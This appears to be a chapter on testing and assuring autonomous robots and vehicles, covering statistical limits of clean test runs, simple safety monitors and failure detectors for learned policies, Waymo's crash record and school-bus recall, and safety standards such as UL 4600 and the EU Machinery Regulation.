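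Clean runs alone never show that the next stage is safe. After 3,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, and at that rate the next 30,000 runs would produce about 30 collisions. The same is true each time the number of runs grows tenfold. The real rate is probably much lower than this upper limit, but the evidence for that has to come from the rest of the safety case. The team may also learn little about the later stages from the early ones. Nobody steps out of a doorway in an empty corridor at night, so 300 clean runs there don't show whether the robot can avoid people who do so during visiting hours.

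Many people object that staged release moves part of the test onto the public. Patients and visitors did not agree to take part, and some of them cannot easily get out of the way. The usual reply is that there is no alternative, because the rarest failures can appear only after more hours of operation than any developer can complete before release. This is correct, but developers sometimes use it to justify too much. It is a reason for the hospital to accept some unknown risk once it has dealt with the known risks, but not for the manufacturer to skip 100 hours of testing with a dummy. The objection is also weaker if the people exposed know about the trial, benefit from it, and can have it stopped.

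### A simple monitor beside a complex controller

Koopman and Wagner also propose pairing a complex controller with a much simpler monitor. The controller operates the robot, while the monitor checks only whether the robot is about to do something dangerous and, if so, switches to a safe fallback, such as braking. For the delivery robot, the monitor could read the laser scanner directly and cut the motor power whenever anything is closer than the robot's stopping distance. Engineers can test such a rule thoroughly, or prove it correct, far more easily than they can a neural network.

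This changes how much the team has to show about the main controller:

$$P(\text{collision})=P(\text{dangerous action})\times P(\text{monitor fails}\mid\text{dangerous action}).$$

Suppose 30,000 clean runs without the monitor support a limit of one dangerous action in 10,000 runs. The monitor then catches all of another 3,000 staged dangers, which supports a limit of one miss in 1,000 dangers. Multiplying the two limits gives a limit of one collision in 10 million runs, using 33,000 tests instead of 30 million.

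The saving is real only if the staged dangers resemble those the controller will cause. In particular, the monitor must not fail for the same reason as the controller. If both use the laser scanner, sunlight on a polished floor can make both fail at once. Suppose a tenth of the dangerous actions have such a shared cause, and the monitor always fails in those cases. The collision rate is then about one in 100,000, a hundred times the calculated rate. A bumper switch, which works by touch, would back up the scanner better than a second scanner would.

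The fallback can also do harm, as braking did for Caltech's van Alice in the junction and flying home did for the drone in the Avis tests. Stopping is a good fallback for a slow robot in a wide corridor, but not for one blocking a lift that a resuscitation team needs. There may be no action that is safe everywhere, in which case the monitor needs some of the judgement its designers hoped to leave out.

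### Monitors for learned policies

A distance rule can prevent a collision, but it cannot detect that a robot arm is folding a sheet badly or carrying a cup to the wrong table. Researchers have therefore built monitors that check a learned policy for signs of failure.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, which consists of two failure detectors. The first checks whether a policy's successive plans agree. Many policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the beginning of it, and then plan again, so successive plans overlap in time. These plans should mostly agree if the policy is working well. A policy in trouble may keep switching, for example between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. Because these policies choose partly at random, two individual plans can differ even when nothing is wrong. The detector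 therefore samples many plans at each step and measures the statistical distance between the old batch and the new one. It adds up these distances during the run and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold, which the team set so that about 95% of known successful runs would stay below it.

A policy can also be consistently wrong, for example by keeping the robot still or putting an object in the wrong place. Sentinel's second detector, a general-purpose vision-language model, assesses from the video so far whether the robot is making progress. In simulated tests where most failures were of this kind, the first detector caught 44% of failures and the two together caught 93%.

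On a real robot that had to push a chair, Sentinel caught all 10 failed runs and raised a false alarm in 1 of 10 successful ones. Ten failed runs are too few to rule out that Sentinel misses a quarter of all failures. Its vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to answer, and a delivery robot would travel 14 metres in that time. Agia and colleagues use the model only for failures that are not urgent, and say that Sentinel detects failures as they happen but does not predict them.

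*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a later monitor designed to give earlier warning. FIPER measures how unfamiliar the scene is and how uncertain the policy's choice of action is. To measure unfamiliarity, it uses a small network trained to copy the outputs of another, fixed network on scenes from successful runs. The copy is accurate for similar scenes but poor for new ones. To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples many plans for the same moment and calculates how scattered they are. Plans that fall into two tight groups, such as left and right, count as fairly certain. The alarm sounds only if both measures are high over a recent stretch of the run.

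| Monitor | Failures caught | Successful runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, real chair task | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| FIPER, average of five tasks | 92% | 35% |
| FIPER with a stricter threshold | 72% | 16% |
| FIPER, alarm if either sign is high | 100% | 95% |

FIPER's results vary a lot between tasks. On the chair task, for which Römer and colleagues reused Sentinel's recordings, it caught every failure and wrongly flagged 7% of successes. On a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, it wrongly flagged 56% of successes. Its correct alarms came on average 30% of the way through the time allowed for the task, which leaves time to intervene.

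False alarms matter more as the policy improves. Suppose a policy fails once in 1,000 runs and makes 100 deliveries a day. With a false-alarm rate of 35%, staff would face 35 needless stops a day and one real failure every ten days, or about 350 false alarms for each real failure. They would probably start to dismiss the alarms without looking. FIPER would probably raise fewer false alarms in familiar surroundings, because Römer and colleagues deliberately altered many of the test scenes.

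Both papers prove a limit on the rate of false alarms, but only for successful runs that resemble the ones used to set the threshold. FIPER's proof does not cover the threshold that gave the 92%. Neither paper proves what share of failures its monitor will catch, because that would require a representative set of failures to learn from. These monitors can prevent many minor accidents, such as broken dishes, but the argument that the robot will not injure a patient still needs the distance rule and the bumper.

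### Waymo's average record

Waymo's robotaxis are the best-documented case of autonomous machines in high-stakes public use. Waymo reports that they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

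| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| With any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |
| With an injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Vehicles colliding at junctions, with injury | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another, with injury | 169 | 88 | 48% |

(The counts in the first two rows follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences.)

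Waymo made this comparison itself, but outsiders can check much of it. The crash counts come from reports that Waymo must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Journal reviewers have examined the method in several papers, but the latest covers 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the current total, so the newest figures have not been peer reviewed. Quartz (2026) adds that the research includes a collaboration with the reinsurance company Swiss Re.

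Drivers don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from the records and raises the human rate to match. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo applies no such correction to serious injuries. Three serious crashes are few enough for luck to matter, but even if the long-run average for that distance were nine, the reduction would be about 85%. Chance and under-reporting therefore cannot explain the result.

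Extra mileage will not remove the comparison's limits. It covers surface streets, not motorways. The five areas get little snow, and Waymo cannot yet adjust for time of day. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the cars could be safer than today's traffic and still be less safe than a careful driver. Analysts cited by Quartz note that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Although the mileage is close to RAND's 275 million, Waymo has updated its software throughout, so no single version has driven that far.

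Before releasing a new software version, Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether it is ready. It uses the crash record later, to check whether its process works. This is sensible, because a crash record covers only software that has already been on the road.

### The recall over stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating reports that Waymo's cars did not always do so. Waymo updated its software in November and recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the defect could make a car slow down or stop for a bus and then drive past while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arms were out.

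The Austin school district told NHTSA that five more violations had happened in November, after software updates, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). The district's lawyer wrote that in one incident a car drove past while a student was still in the road. By late January, Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, counted 23 recorded violations in Austin and nine in Atlanta. By then, a second federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, had opened an investigation.

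Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a failed fallback, citing the Safety Board's preliminary findings. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on past the extended stop arms. Requesting help was what a designer would want the car to do, but a safety case that relies on remote assistants needs evidence of how often they err, just as it does for a sensor.

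In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the defect. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying most of the incidents happened after the date of the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is some evidence of a repair, but a citation depends on a camera on the bus and a report to the police, and schools close for the summer, when there are fewer buses to pass.

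Waymo could offer stronger evidence. It says its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week. By the rule of three, 3,000 consecutive encounters without a violation would support a violation rate below one in 1,000. The fleet could have that many encounters in a week or two while schools are in session, but someone independent would need to check the video of every one.

### How a good average and a specific defect can both be real

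Waymo said in January that none of the school bus incidents had led to a collision. If so, none of them appear in the injury figures, which include only actual harm. But a car that passes a school bus with its stop arms out takes away the protection they are meant to give, even if no child is crossing at the time.

Even if there had been injuries, the average could have hidden them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet has a tenth of the human injury rate on ordinary roads but 20 times the human rate near stopped school buses, which account for one mile in 10,000. Its overall rate, relative to human drivers, is

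$$0.9999\times0.1+0.0001\times20\approx0.102.$$

The company could truthfully report about 90% fewer injuries even if its cars were 20 times as dangerous near the school bus.

Waymo says it is confident that its cars behave better than human drivers around school buses, and it may be right. The Safety Board found that six vehicles passed the bus in the January incident, and only one was a Waymo. Still, being better than average is a weak defence for a defect the company knows about. Because the whole fleet runs the same software, one correct repair would fix thousands of cars at once, which is impossible with human drivers.

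On 23 January, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near her school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before contact and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. Even if the model is right, it only compares how well each driver brakes in the same situation. It doesn't show whether the car should have been going more slowly outside a school at drop-off time, which NHTSA is also investigating.

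The episode also shows why somebody outside the company needs the power to withdraw approval. The Austin district asked Waymo to stay away from schools during drop-off and pick-up hours until it had fixed the problem. This would have left most of the service running, much like going back one stage in a staged release. According to the district, Waymo refused. Waymo's average record did not address the district's concern, which was about a few streets at particular hours.

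### What three sets of rules require before use

A developer could face very different questions depending on which rules apply. The rules include UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products; Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons; and the European Union's Machinery Regulation.

| Rules | Force | Required before use | Does it set a failure rate? |
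|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600, third edition (2023) | Voluntary | A safety case and an independent assessment of it | No. The developer chooses its measures and defends them |
| Directive 3000.09, January 2023 version | Binding within the US military | Realistic testing, legal review and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials | No |
| Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | Law, applying from 20 January 2027 | A risk assessment, compliance with listed safety requirements, and technical documentation | Not itself, though supporting standards do for some functions |

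UL 4600 requires the developer to make a safety case, which is an argument that the system is acceptably safe. It lists many things the case must address, including sensor faults and careless pedestrians, but doesn't prescribe particular tests or a pass mark. After release, the developer must keep measuring whether the assumptions in the case still hold. Koopman was the standard's main author, and it was written largely with road vehicles in mind. Its weakness is that the quality of the result depends on how honestly the developer argues and how skilled the assessor is.

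Directive 3000.09 mainly sets out a process. Autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and tries to defeat it. The operational profile is unusually hard to write because the enemy will look for conditions that cause failure. The directive calls for minimising the probability and consequences of failures but sets no numerical limit. Weapons subject to senior review need approval before formal development and again before use, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

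The Machinery Regulation would probably cover the delivery robot if its maker sold it in Europe after January 2027. For most machines, the manufacturer assesses the risks, documents how it has dealt with them and declares that the product meets the regulation's requirements. The manufacturer must involve an outside body when a safety function relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether that term covers a network whose weights no longer change after sale.

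Numerical criteria come from the technical standards that manufacturers use to show compliance. One of them, ISO 13849-1, grades the safety-related parts of a control system by their rate of dangerous failures. A part at the second-highest level, "d", may have between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$ dangerous failures per hour. Engineers calculate this rate mostly from the failure rates of electronic and mechanical components, so it is not equivalent to Musa's target, although it looks similar. It indicates how often the emergency stop will break. A hospital could therefore receive a delivery robot with all its paperwork in order and still have to ask the manufacturer how often the robot's messages are late when the corridor is full.
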